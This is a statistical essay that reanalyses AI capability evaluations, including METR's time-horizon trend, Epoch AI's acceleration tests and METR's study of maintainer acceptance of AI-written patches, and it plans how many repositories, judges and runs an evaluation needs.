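METR measures a task's length by averaging the times of people's successful attempts where it can, and it estimates that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of the true length. For 29% of the tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four. Long tasks depend most on estimates, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR models the errors as normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1.05 for an estimate. The 95% range for an estimate is therefore a factor of 7.8 in each direction, so a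 task estimated at eight hours could take anywhere from one hour to 63.

Some of these errors have no effect on the trend. Suppose the recorded times are related to the true times by

recorded time = c × (true time)^k

Suppose the measured length of a task is c times its true length raised to the power k. If everyone takes twice as long as they should, c is 2 and k is 1. Every horizon doubles, but the doubling time is unchanged because c cancels, as a judge's severity does when comparing models. The exponent k doesn't cancel, because it stretches or compresses the scale. If k is 1.1, the lengths of long tasks are overestimated more than those of short ones, and a measured doubling time of 131 days corresponds to a true one of 144.

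*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the results. This widened the intervals for horizons by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the available data could not show whether more skilled people did the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, so k would be below 1 and true progress would be faster than the chart suggests.

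Random errors can also distort the newest estimates, because the longest recorded task times are more likely to be overestimates. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring its effect on the horizons and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If horizons double every 131 days, that reduction equals about 85 days of progress. METR considers the correction very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

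Even if human times were measured exactly, they would be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for the models and found that difficulty barely increased between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's trend. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its units of minutes and hours are misleading.

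### Trends across models that share tasks

For models released since 2023, METR's January estimate of the doubling time was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. METR computed the interval by bootstrapping over task families, tasks and runs, and interprets it as the range to expect from an entirely new set of tasks. For individual horizons, METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. The January announcement doesn't specify whether the doubling-time bootstrap also does this or uses the same sample of tasks for all the models in each round.

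Drawing items separately for each model would cause two errors. If one model got an easy draw and the next a hard one, the difference in difficulty would look like a difference between the models, so item difficulty, which should cancel, would add to the slope's variance. Separate draws would also keep item-specific trends from tilting the trend line, because they tilt it only when all the models face the same unusual set of items.

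If item difficulty has a variance of 800 in the earlier example, with four models treated as fixed, separate draws for each model would give a standard error of 2.1 points per year instead of the correct 1.9. With 14 models evenly spread over the same three years, separate draws would give 1.36 instead of 1.44. Separate draws can therefore make the interval too wide or too narrow, depending on the number of models and how much items differ. METR could avoid both errors by drawing one set of families and tasks per round, refitting every model's horizon on that set and then fitting the trend line.

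Time Horizon 1.1 gives direct evidence that the choice of tasks affects the slope of METR's trend line. It kept 155 of the previous suite's 170 tasks, revising some of them, and added 73. The new suite lowered the two GPT-4 time-horizon estimates by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new figure is barely inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, which was meant for completely new tasks. Because the suites share about two-thirds of their tasks, the two estimates should have been closer than that interval suggests. METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution, though it had also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 earlier models.

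The software that runs the tests can also change the slope of the trend. METR switched systems when it changed its task suite, and reran five models on the old tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old system in paired tests, although the intervals for their horizons overlapped almost completely. On the new suite, the effect was very small for the three models that METR tested on both systems. But if evaluators keep improving their scaffolds and never rerun old models, some of the apparent progress will come from the scaffolds.

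METR's interval also leaves out scatter, because METR resamples only tasks and runs. As a rough check, an ordinary regression on the seven models whose new estimates METR listed in January gives a doubling time of 138 days, with an interval of 111 to 181. This interval reflects only the gaps between the models and the line, which include scatter and some measurement error, and it misses item-specific trends. Each interval leaves out a source of error that the other includes, so the full uncertainty is probably larger than either.

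METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI. In mid-2026 the list lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Bootstrapping over tasks cannot show how the trend line would change if those models were included.

### Four curves that fit equally well

The calculations so far have assumed that the logarithm of the time horizon follows a straight line, which means a constant doubling time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests this assumption with a Bayesian item-response model. Each task's difficulty depends on the time it takes humans, plus a deviation specific to that task. Each AI model's ability depends on its release date, plus a deviation specific to that model. The item-response model estimates all of these together,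 with the same tasks for every AI model, and treats scatter as error.

The analysis compares four trends fitted to models up to December 2025: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. All four predicted success rates with an average squared error of 0.067.

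The four curves give very different forecasts. The curve that levels off almost never reaches tasks that would take a person a month, while the other three all reach them eventually. For 80% success on tasks that would take a person 125 years, an equal mix of the quadratic and power-law curves gives an average date of about April 2031, and the straight line gives a date roughly 1.7 years later. A narrow interval around any one of these curves would leave out the uncertainty about which curve is right.

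Tasks that took humans the same time also varied widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. The analysis concludes from this variation that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. That seems too strong, because METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the curve already reflects much of the variation. The analysis also treats human times as exact and acknowledges that its intervals are therefore too narrow.

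### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by how well they forecast. It fits eight curves to the early models, predicts the results of models released over the following six months, then adds one more model and repeats. It does this for four measures of capability, using data from 2022 or 2023 onwards for most of them.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier kinds of model. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise rate.

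This is compatible with the item-response analysis, which did not test a line with a break. A line with a break can also forecast better than a single line, but that does not show which accelerating curve will fit the next few years.

The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The agreement among the other three measures is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be, because they concentrate on programming and mathematics and score many of the same models.

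Epoch AI tested the stability of its rankings by leaving out single models or blocks of dates and checking whether another curve became the best. It describes this as an approximate stability check, not a formal confidence interval. The check changes which models are included but keeps their scores fixed, whereas METR's bootstrap changes the tasks and keeps the models fixed. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with interpolated daily values, since more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Its main conclusions did not change.

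### The claims of autumn 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) drew on internal evidence about Anthropic's models and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3 times. This range supports some acceleration, but it could have been modest or very large.

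The estimate also depends on which models are included and on the shape of the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart with different subsets of models and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the data well. dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models on the chart are other versions of public ones. If so, they are near-duplicates and shouldn't count as independent evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle these questions by repeating the full analysis.

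Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's public results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

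A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is inside January's interval of 107 to 161. The drop from January's estimate of 131 days is also smaller than the drop from 165 to 131 that came with the previous change of task suite. The new figure could therefore reflect faster progress or an unchanged trend measured on different tasks. Estimating the trend in both periods from the same tasks, and running the new tasks on older models that are still available, would help to distinguish these explanations.

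## A worked case: four maintainers, three repositories and 296 AI-written patches

In March 2026, METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR studied whether the maintainers of open-source projects would accept AI-written patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It found a large gap between passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers, and weaker evidence that the gap was growing. All the judgments came from four maintainers of three repositories. The published error bars don't account for this, but the results are detailed enough to recompute them.

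### How the study worked

METR studied patches that five models had written for 95 issues in scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released between June 2024 and September 2025. Current maintainers reviewed 296 patches, the 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed, and decided whether to merge each one into the project's main code. The main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as rejected.

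Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers, who were not told where any patch came from, accepted 68% of these. The study therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. It doesn't adjust the automated scores because all the human patches pass the tests.

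The table gives the results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A positive trend difference means that the automated score rose faster.

| Version | Automated score minus maintainers' score | Difference in trend, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for the human baseline (headline) | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Adjusted, without GPT-5 | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |

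The adjusted and unadjusted gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and about 23% were accepted. So the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the passing AI patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. The unadjusted gap can't be negative, since a patch that fails the tests counts as rejected. The adjusted gap is more informative because it is positive only if maintainers accept passing AI patches less often than human patches.

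The observed difference of 9.6 points a year between the two trends is not evidence that newer models' passing patches were worse. The published figures imply that automated scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance rates by about 18. Acceptance rates would have risen more slowly than automated scores even if maintainers had accepted the same share of passing patches from every model, and the difference would have been larger, at about 12 points a year.

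### What the intervals leave out

METR computed its intervals by bootstrapping individual patches. Five models and 95 issues make 475 patches, and √(0.349 × 0.651/475) is 2.2 points, which matches the published standard error of the unadjusted gap. This is the standard formula for independent results, but the patches were related in several ways. The issue counts below come from *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether coding agents follow projects' rules.

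| Repository | Issues | Maintainers | Who reviewed the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 32 | 2 | One of the two, chosen at random for each patch |
| Sphinx | 44 | 1 | The same person throughout |
| pytest | 19 | 1 | The same person throughout |

Models are crossed with issues, while issues and maintainers are nested in repositories.

Ignoring the shared issues makes the error bar on the gap too narrow and the one on the trend difference too wide. Suppose two models' results on the same issue have a correlation of 0.3. With five patches per issue, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, and the standard error of the gap rises from 2.7 to 4.0 points. The standard error of the trend difference falls from 5.5 to about 4.6, because effects shared by all five models cancel out of a slope.

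The human baseline adds error that METR says its intervals don't include. An acceptance rate of 68% on 47 patches has a standard error of 6.8 points. Dividing by this rate adds about 3.4 points of error to the adjusted gap, more than the whole published standard error. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is 4.3 points.

The maintainers' severity also affects the gap between the automated score and the acceptance rate, because a strict maintainer lowers only the acceptance rate. Severity therefore doesn't cancel as it does when one judge compares two models. Adjusting for the human patches removes part of the effect, since a strict maintainer should reject more of those as well. But if a maintainer particularly dislikes the way AI models write code, the adjustment doesn't remove the effect of that dislike.

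In Sphinx and pytest, there is no way to separate the maintainer from the repository. The gap measured in pytest is

gap = overall average + effect of pytest + effect of its maintainer + chance

Every pytest patch has the same two middle terms, so the data determine only their sum. The gap in pytest was 43.1 points, by far the largest of the three. Agents may handle pytest's conventions badly, or this maintainer may be stricter than pytest's other maintainers. Having the same person review another thousand patches would not separate these explanations. In scikit-learn, the random split lets us compare the two maintainers' average strictness, but no patch went to both, so we can't tell how often they would disagree about the same code.

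### Treating the three repositories as a sample

The study gives separate results for each repository, adjusted for the human baseline.

| Repository | Gap (standard error) | Trend difference per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |
| Simple average | 28.2 | 11.0 |

The simple average estimates the gap for the typical repository, so pytest's 19 issues count as much as Sphinx's 44. To generalize to other repositories, we treat each row as one observation. The three gaps differ from their average by −9.9, −4.9 and 14.9. The squares of these differences add up to 344, so the variance is 344/2, or 172, and the standard error of the average is √(172/3), or 7.6 points. The same calculation for the trend gives a standard error of 11.6 points a year.

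With three clusters, and so two degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30.

| Claim | Gap | Trend difference per year |
|---|---|---|
| Headline, patches resampled | 24.2 ± 5.3 | 9.6 ± 10.8 |
| These three repositories, equal weights | 28.2 ± 5.3 | 11.0 ± 10.7 |
| Repositories like these | 28.2 ± 32.6 | 11.0 ± 49.8 |

The middle row combines the three published standard errors and treats the repositories as fixed. Its intervals are almost exactly as wide as METR's, so equal weighting doesn't explain the wider intervals in the last row.

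For repositories in general, the interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 61 points. The adjusted gap can't exceed the automated pass rate, which averaged 58% here, so the interval covers nearly every value the gap could take. The interval for the trend is even less useful because it includes both a gap that closes by 39 points a year and one that widens by 61.

Weighting the repositories by their number of issues gives an average gap of 25.6 points, with a clustered standard error of 5.4, and narrows the first interval somewhat, to about 2 to 49. This interval just excludes zero, but it isn't strong evidence of a gap, because the result depends on how we weight three repositories and the standard error is probably too small with so few clusters of unequal size.

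### How much repositories differ

Part of the spread between the three gaps is chance, since each comes from a limited number of patches. The squared standard errors average 21.7, so the estimated variance of the true gaps is

172.0 − 21.7 ≈ 150 squared points

The square root of this variance, 12.3 points, is the estimated standard deviation between repositories, each taken together with its maintainers. This spread accounts for 87% of the squared standard error of the average. Even with unlimited patches from the same three repositories, the standard error would fall only from 7.6 to 7.1 points.

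The estimate of 150 is very rough. With two degrees of freedom, and if gaps are normally distributed, the standard deviation between repositories could be anywhere from about 5 points to more than 80. The estimate is also probably too high. The issue-weighted average of 25.6 differs from the headline of 24.2, which suggests that each repository's gap was adjusted with its own human baseline. Maintainers reviewed a random half of the human patches, so those baselines would rest on only about 16, 22 and nine patches. Allowing for the error in those baselines, and for a correlation of 0.3 between patches on the same issue, would lower the estimate to about 100.

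Real differences between projects would not be surprising. Dang and colleagues extracted 823 mandatory contribution rules from the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and found that only 12 of those rules resembled a rule in another project. Some rules conflict. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, and Flask forbids one. But the number of rules doesn't explain the pattern here, because scikit-learn has 146 rules and the smallest gap, while pytest has 22 rules and the largest gap.

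METR checked whether its sample was representative by comparing automated pass rates on the 95 issues with those on all 500, and found them close. This suggests the sampled issues are about as difficult as the full set, but it gives little evidence about maintainers' standards in other repositories. The five largest repositories supply more than 80% of the benchmark (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). METR's study covers two of those five and leaves out Django, the largest.

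The evidence for a gap within these three projects is stronger. The gap is 4.0 published standard errors from zero in scikit-learn, 5.7 in Sphinx and 8.3 in pytest. Under assumptions that allow for shared issues and separate baselines, it would remain clear in Sphinx and pytest but would be only about 1.9 standard errors from zero in scikit-learn. Even so, scikit-learn's maintainers did reject many patches that passed the tests.

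The trend difference is much weaker. It has the opposite sign in scikit-learn, and METR itself calls the overall result only suggestive. The difference falls to 4.1 without GPT-5, which was not the leading model when it came out. The standard error of 12.1 for that version looks too large, because leaving out one of these five models should raise it only to about 6, but even then the difference could easily be chance.

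### Caveats about the reviews

Several features of the study affect the size of the gap but not its error bars. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects better prompting could fix many of the problems. The patches also all came from one scaffold.

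The reviews also differed from normal ones. Maintainers could not run the project's automated checks on the old versions of the code, and they may have recognized human patches that their own project had merged. If they did, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted gap too large. Maintainers were also told to ignore missing tests, normally a reason to request changes, and this favoured the models.

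Counting every failing patch as rejected could also exaggerate the gap. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. On one of those issues, or 3.7%, the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution. The Wilson interval runs from 0.7% to 18%. At 3.7%, maintainers would accept another 1.6% of all the AI patches, which would lower the adjusted gap by about two points. At 18%, the gap would shrink by about 11 points. The 31 patches were not a random sample, so this range is only a rough guide. Brand and Denain, who examined issues that the leading agents had failed, estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's issues are flawed, for instance because the tests are too strict.

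Maintainers saw the same issue several times, once for each model that had passed it, and might have become stricter or more lenient. METR sent out the patches in waves, with each issue at most once per wave, and tested whether acceptance changed from one wave to the next. Acceptance rose by an estimated 1.6 points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7. This is no evidence of an effect, but the data would also fit an increase of 8 points per wave, which would add up over several waves.

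The gap looks even larger as a time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon is about 50 minutes on the automated scores but only about eight minutes by the maintainers' standard. Most of the benchmark's tasks are short, so both figures depend heavily on the fitted curve. The interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to +2 months, and METR says it is hard to take seriously. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, doubts the gap will matter for long, because even a tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months. His argument relies on trends measured elsewhere, since we can't tell from this study how fast the time horizon is growing by the maintainers' standard.

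### The claim that models had stopped improving

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much stronger conclusion from the same study. It argued that maintainers' acceptance rates had not risen since early 2025, and that language models had therefore not improved at programming for over a year.

The argument compares three curves by how well they predict the five models' average acceptance rates. Each curve is fitted to four of the models and scored by its squared error on the fifth, with each model left out in turn.

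| Curve | Average squared error | Typical error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.0129 | 11.4 |
| One step up in late 2024 | 0.0117 | 10.8 |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 |

The constant did best, but each score averages only five squared errors, and the typical errors differ by less than 1.5 points. A constant over the whole period would also mean that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the post argues for a curve that allows for a step between them. That step is hard to test by leaving out one model at a time, because only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before it. Without that model, there are no data on how high the curve should be before the step.

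A straight line is at a disadvantage here even if it is correct. To predict Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it has to extrapolate back eight months from four models released within seven months of each other. Let v be the variance of the noise in one model's average and β the true improvement per year. With these release dates, the expected squared errors are

Straight line, if the true trend is straight: 2.4v

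Constant: 1.25v + 0.31β²

The constant therefore does better on average than the trend unless β is more than about 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise. Chance variation between patches gives each adjusted acceptance rate a standard error of about 6.4 points, so even if the real improvement were 12 points a year, the trend would do no better than the constant. If models also scatter around the trend by 6 points, the threshold rises to about 17 points a year. METR's figures imply an improvement of about 18 points a year, which is barely above that.

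Progress may have stalled after February 2025, but four models are too few to tell. A slope fitted to them would have a 95% interval of about ±28 points a year from patch-level noise alone, wide enough to include either a standstill or rapid progress. GPT-5 is the only OpenAI model of the four, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. Without GPT-5, the results imply that adjusted acceptance of the Claude models rose by roughly 25 points a year.

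Acceptance rates can also rise because models solve more issues, even if the code in their passing patches is no better. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 issues to Claude Sonnet 4's 108, and DeepSeek's V3.2 solved 133 to R1's 79. On issues that both models in a pair had solved, automatic checks found no consistent improvement in code quality. If maintainers judged the patches the same way, they would accept a similar share of each model's passing patches but more of the newer model's patches in total. This fits the trend in the four-maintainer study better than flat acceptance rates would, although automatic checks can't replace a maintainer's judgment.

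Entropic Thoughts acknowledges that newer models may have improved, but says that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any model after Claude Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026 the AI company Cognition released a benchmark for this purpose, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Maintainers of 36 repositories wrote 150 tasks and the criteria for an acceptable patch, and each model attempted each task five times. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. These scores are not comparable with METR's acceptance rates, because the tasks are harder and an AI model grades some of the criteria.

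Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), a newsletter whose author worked on the benchmark, reports a large acceleration in the benchmark's results towards December 2025. That acceleration would have come after the last model in the maintainer study. But Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the models ran in different scaffolds, which could account for some of the acceleration.

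## How many tasks, repositories, judges and runs to buy

The maintainer study had 95 issues but only three repositories, and differences between repositories caused most of its uncertainty. Whether adding repositories would have been a better use of money than adding issues depends on their costs as well as the variances. METR found its maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour, so adding an issue meant paying for more review time, while adding a repository also meant finding a maintainer who would take part.

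### Variances and prices

Suppose models A and B attempt the same issues, and one judge grades both outputs on each issue. The evaluation has R repositories, N issues in total, J judges who share the work equally, and T runs per model in total. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = 2 × [σ²(mr)/R + σ²(mi)/N + σ²(mj)/J + σ²(e)/T]

The first three components are the model's interactions with repositories, issues and judges. The last, σ²(e), combines chance variation between runs with disagreement over single outputs. The total cost is

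Cost = c(r)R + c(i)N + c(j)J + c(t)T

where c(r) is the price of adding a repository before any of its issues, c(i) of preparing an issue, c(j) of recruiting or calibrating a judge, and c(t) of one graded run by each model.

One more repository reduces the sum in brackets by about σ²(mr)/R², so a dollar spent on repositories reduces it by σ²(mr)/[c(r)R²]. A dollar spent on issues reduces it by σ²(mi)/[c(i)N²]. If these differ, moving money to the facet with the larger reduction improves precision at no extra cost. The best design makes them equal, which gives the best number of issues per repository:

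N/R = √[c(r)/c(i) × σ²(mi)/σ²(mr)]

This is the square root of [(cost of a cluster / cost of an item) × (within-cluster variance / between-cluster variance)]. If every issue gets the same number of runs, the cost of those runs belongs in c(i) and their variance in σ²(mi). The formula does not depend on the budget, so an evaluator with twice as much money should buy twice as many repositories and keep the same number of issues in each.

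The same rule works for any two facets. In the earlier example with 200 items and two judges, the variances were 0.04 for model × item, 0.15 for the residual and 0.002 for model × judge. If calibrating a judge costs as much as 25 items, the best ratio is one judge for every 49 items, or four judges for 200 items.

The formula usually gives fractions, and some of its answers are impossible, such as fewer runs than issues. For small designs, it is easier to list every combination the budget allows and calculate the variance of each. Stanford AIMS Lab likewise treats the choice of items and raters as a search for the most reliable design at each budget.

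### When to repeat a run

Repeated runs reduce only what Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls *prediction noise*, the variation between a model's answers to one question. New items also reduce *data noise*, which comes from sampling questions. The best number of runs per item is

T/N = √[c(i)/c(t) × σ²(e)/σ²(mi)]

The number of runs per item must be a whole number, so a second run is worthwhile only when the expression under the root exceeds 2. If a benchmark already contains unused items, c(i) is close to zero, so the evaluator should run each of them once before repeating any.

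In the earlier invented data with eight items and four runs, the difference between models A and B had a variance of 0.14 between items and 0.21 between runs. If preparing a new item cost more than about 1.3 times as much as running both models once, a second run per item would be worth buying. If it cost ten times as much as running both models once, four runs per item would be best.

Messing compared strategies on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One strategy asked each question three times. Another followed a D study, which added new questions first and new prompt wordings once the questions had run out. At the same budget, the repeating strategy had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. If the repeats added no information, asking a third as many questions would multiply the error by √3, or about 1.7. At larger budgets, the D-study strategy also had about half the error of one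 that asked every question once with a single wording, but this gain matters only if the score is supposed to hold for other wordings.

Reallocating a fixed budget sometimes helps only a little. Messing compared 360 designs for the safety benchmark AILuminate. At the original budget, using fewer items and more judges cut the standard error by only 9%. Using three judges and three wordings cut it much more, but at nine times the cost.

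### Redesigning the maintainer study

The gap between the automated and maintainers' scores has an estimated variance of 150 squared points between repositories. The headline standard error of 2.7 points on 95 issues implies a variance of about 690 per issue within repositories, averaged over the five models' patches. With equal numbers of issues in each repository,

SE² = 150/R + 690/N

With 95 issues from three repositories, the standard error is √(50 + 7.3), or 7.6 points. Spreading the same issues over 12 repositories would reduce it to √(12.5 + 7.3), or 4.4 points.

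The best number of issues per repository is 2.1 × √[c(r)/c(i)], where c(r) is the cost of adding a repository and c(i) is the cost of reviewing an issue. If, hypothetically, adding a repository cost as much as reviewing ten issues, the best number would be about seven. METR averaged 32, which would have been best only if adding a repository cost as much as reviewing about 220 issues.

Prices in this table are multiples of the cost of reviewing one issue. The intervals use the t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom.

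| Repositories | Issues | Cost | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 7.6 | ±32.6 |
| 5 | 75 | 125 | 6.3 | ±17.4 |
| 7 | 55 | 125 | 5.8 | ±14.3 |
| 9 | 35 | 125 | 6.0 | ±13.9 |
| 12 | 95 | 215 | 4.4 | ±9.8 |

Moving from three repositories to seven cuts the standard error by less than a quarter but more than halves the width of the confidence interval, because the multiplier on the standard error falls from 4.30 to 2.45. The formula for the best cluster size doesn't include this effect, so when there are few clusters, it is sensible to use slightly more than the formula gives.

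These variance components are rough estimates. Allowing for patches that share an issue, and for error in each repository's human baseline, would change them to about 100 and 1,500. The standard error would then be 7.0 points with three repositories and 4.9 with 12, a smaller but still large improvement.

The between-repository variance is much less certain than that adjustment suggests, since its 95% interval runs from about 25 to 6,800. The upper end is unrealistic for a gap in percentage points, but the data are consistent with a value several times 150. At the same hypothetical prices, the best number of issues per repository could be anything from 17 down to one.

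The number of issues per repository does not have to be exactly optimal. With seven issues per repository, the standard error would be 9% above the lowest possible for the same cost if the true variance were 25, and 19% above it if the variance were 6,800. With 32 issues per repository, it would be 5% and 86% above. A moderate number of issues per repository is therefore a good choice when the variance is unknown.

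Planners of medical trials sometimes use a *maximin* design, which is the best design for the least favourable plausible values. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* does this by putting the largest plausible variance and intraclass correlation into its formulas. For the maintainer study, a planner might set an upper limit of 400 on the variance between repositories, a standard deviation of 20 points, and would then use about four issues from each repository.

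A redesigned study would also need human-written patches from every repository, which raises c(r). Each new repository would bring a new maintainer, so the average would cover more repositories and more maintainers. Separating the effect of the repository from that of the maintainer would require at least some repositories to have two maintainers who review the same patches.

SWE-bench Verified would not work for this design because some of its repositories have only one or two issues. It is also becoming less useful for testing new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called it increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Cognition recruited maintainers from 36 repositories for FrontierCode, so a company can recruit on the necessary scale. If the components above applied to FrontierCode's 150 tasks,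 the standard error would be about 3 points.

### Scaffolds in 22 agent benchmarks

The choice of scaffold can limit precision in the same way as the choice of repository. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 30,859 attempts on 22 agent benchmarks. Of these attempts, 29,923 come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a group at Princeton University, and cover 1,117 tasks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with each reasoning-effort setting counted as a separate model. The other 13 benchmarks come from Harbor Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks used to check the results.

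For each of the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian mixed model to the pass/fail results, with m for the model, s for the scaffold and i for the task:

logit P(pass) = β + u(m) + u(s) + u(i) + u(ms) + u(mi) + u(si)

They then calculated two reliabilities. To rank models in general, only σ²(m) is signal:

Eρ²(model) = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(ms)/n(s) + σ²(mi)/n(i) + σ²(e)/(n(s)n(i))]

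A company choosing a complete product wants to rank *systems*, meaning particular combinations of model and scaffold. Scaffold differences then count as signal, S = σ²(m) + σ²(s) + σ²(ms), and only the choice of tasks adds error:

Eρ²(system) = S / (S + [σ²(mi) + σ²(si) + σ²(e)]/n(i))

On the logit scale, σ²(e) is fixed at π²/3.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | System reliability | Model reliability | Model, unlimited tasks |
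|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
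| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

These benchmarks rank systems consistently, with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but their reliabilities for ranking models range from 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliabilities for models by at most 0.10. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and nearly all of its remaining error comes from models that do better with one scaffold than another.

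The model reliabilities seem to describe an evaluation with one scaffold, although every benchmark used two or three. The published variance shares reproduce them only when n(s), the number of scaffolds, is set to 1. With two scaffolds, the reliability for SWE-bench Verified Mini would rise from 0.54 to about 0.70, while unlimited tasks would add only 0.01. This makes the low reliabilities less worrying and strengthens the case for using more scaffolds.

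The data on scaffolds are thin. USACO has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 model–scaffold pairs, so just one model ran with both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of the 24 models did. One or two models are too few to estimate a model × scaffold variance well. Most benchmarks also compare a general scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and such a pair is not a random sample of scaffolds.

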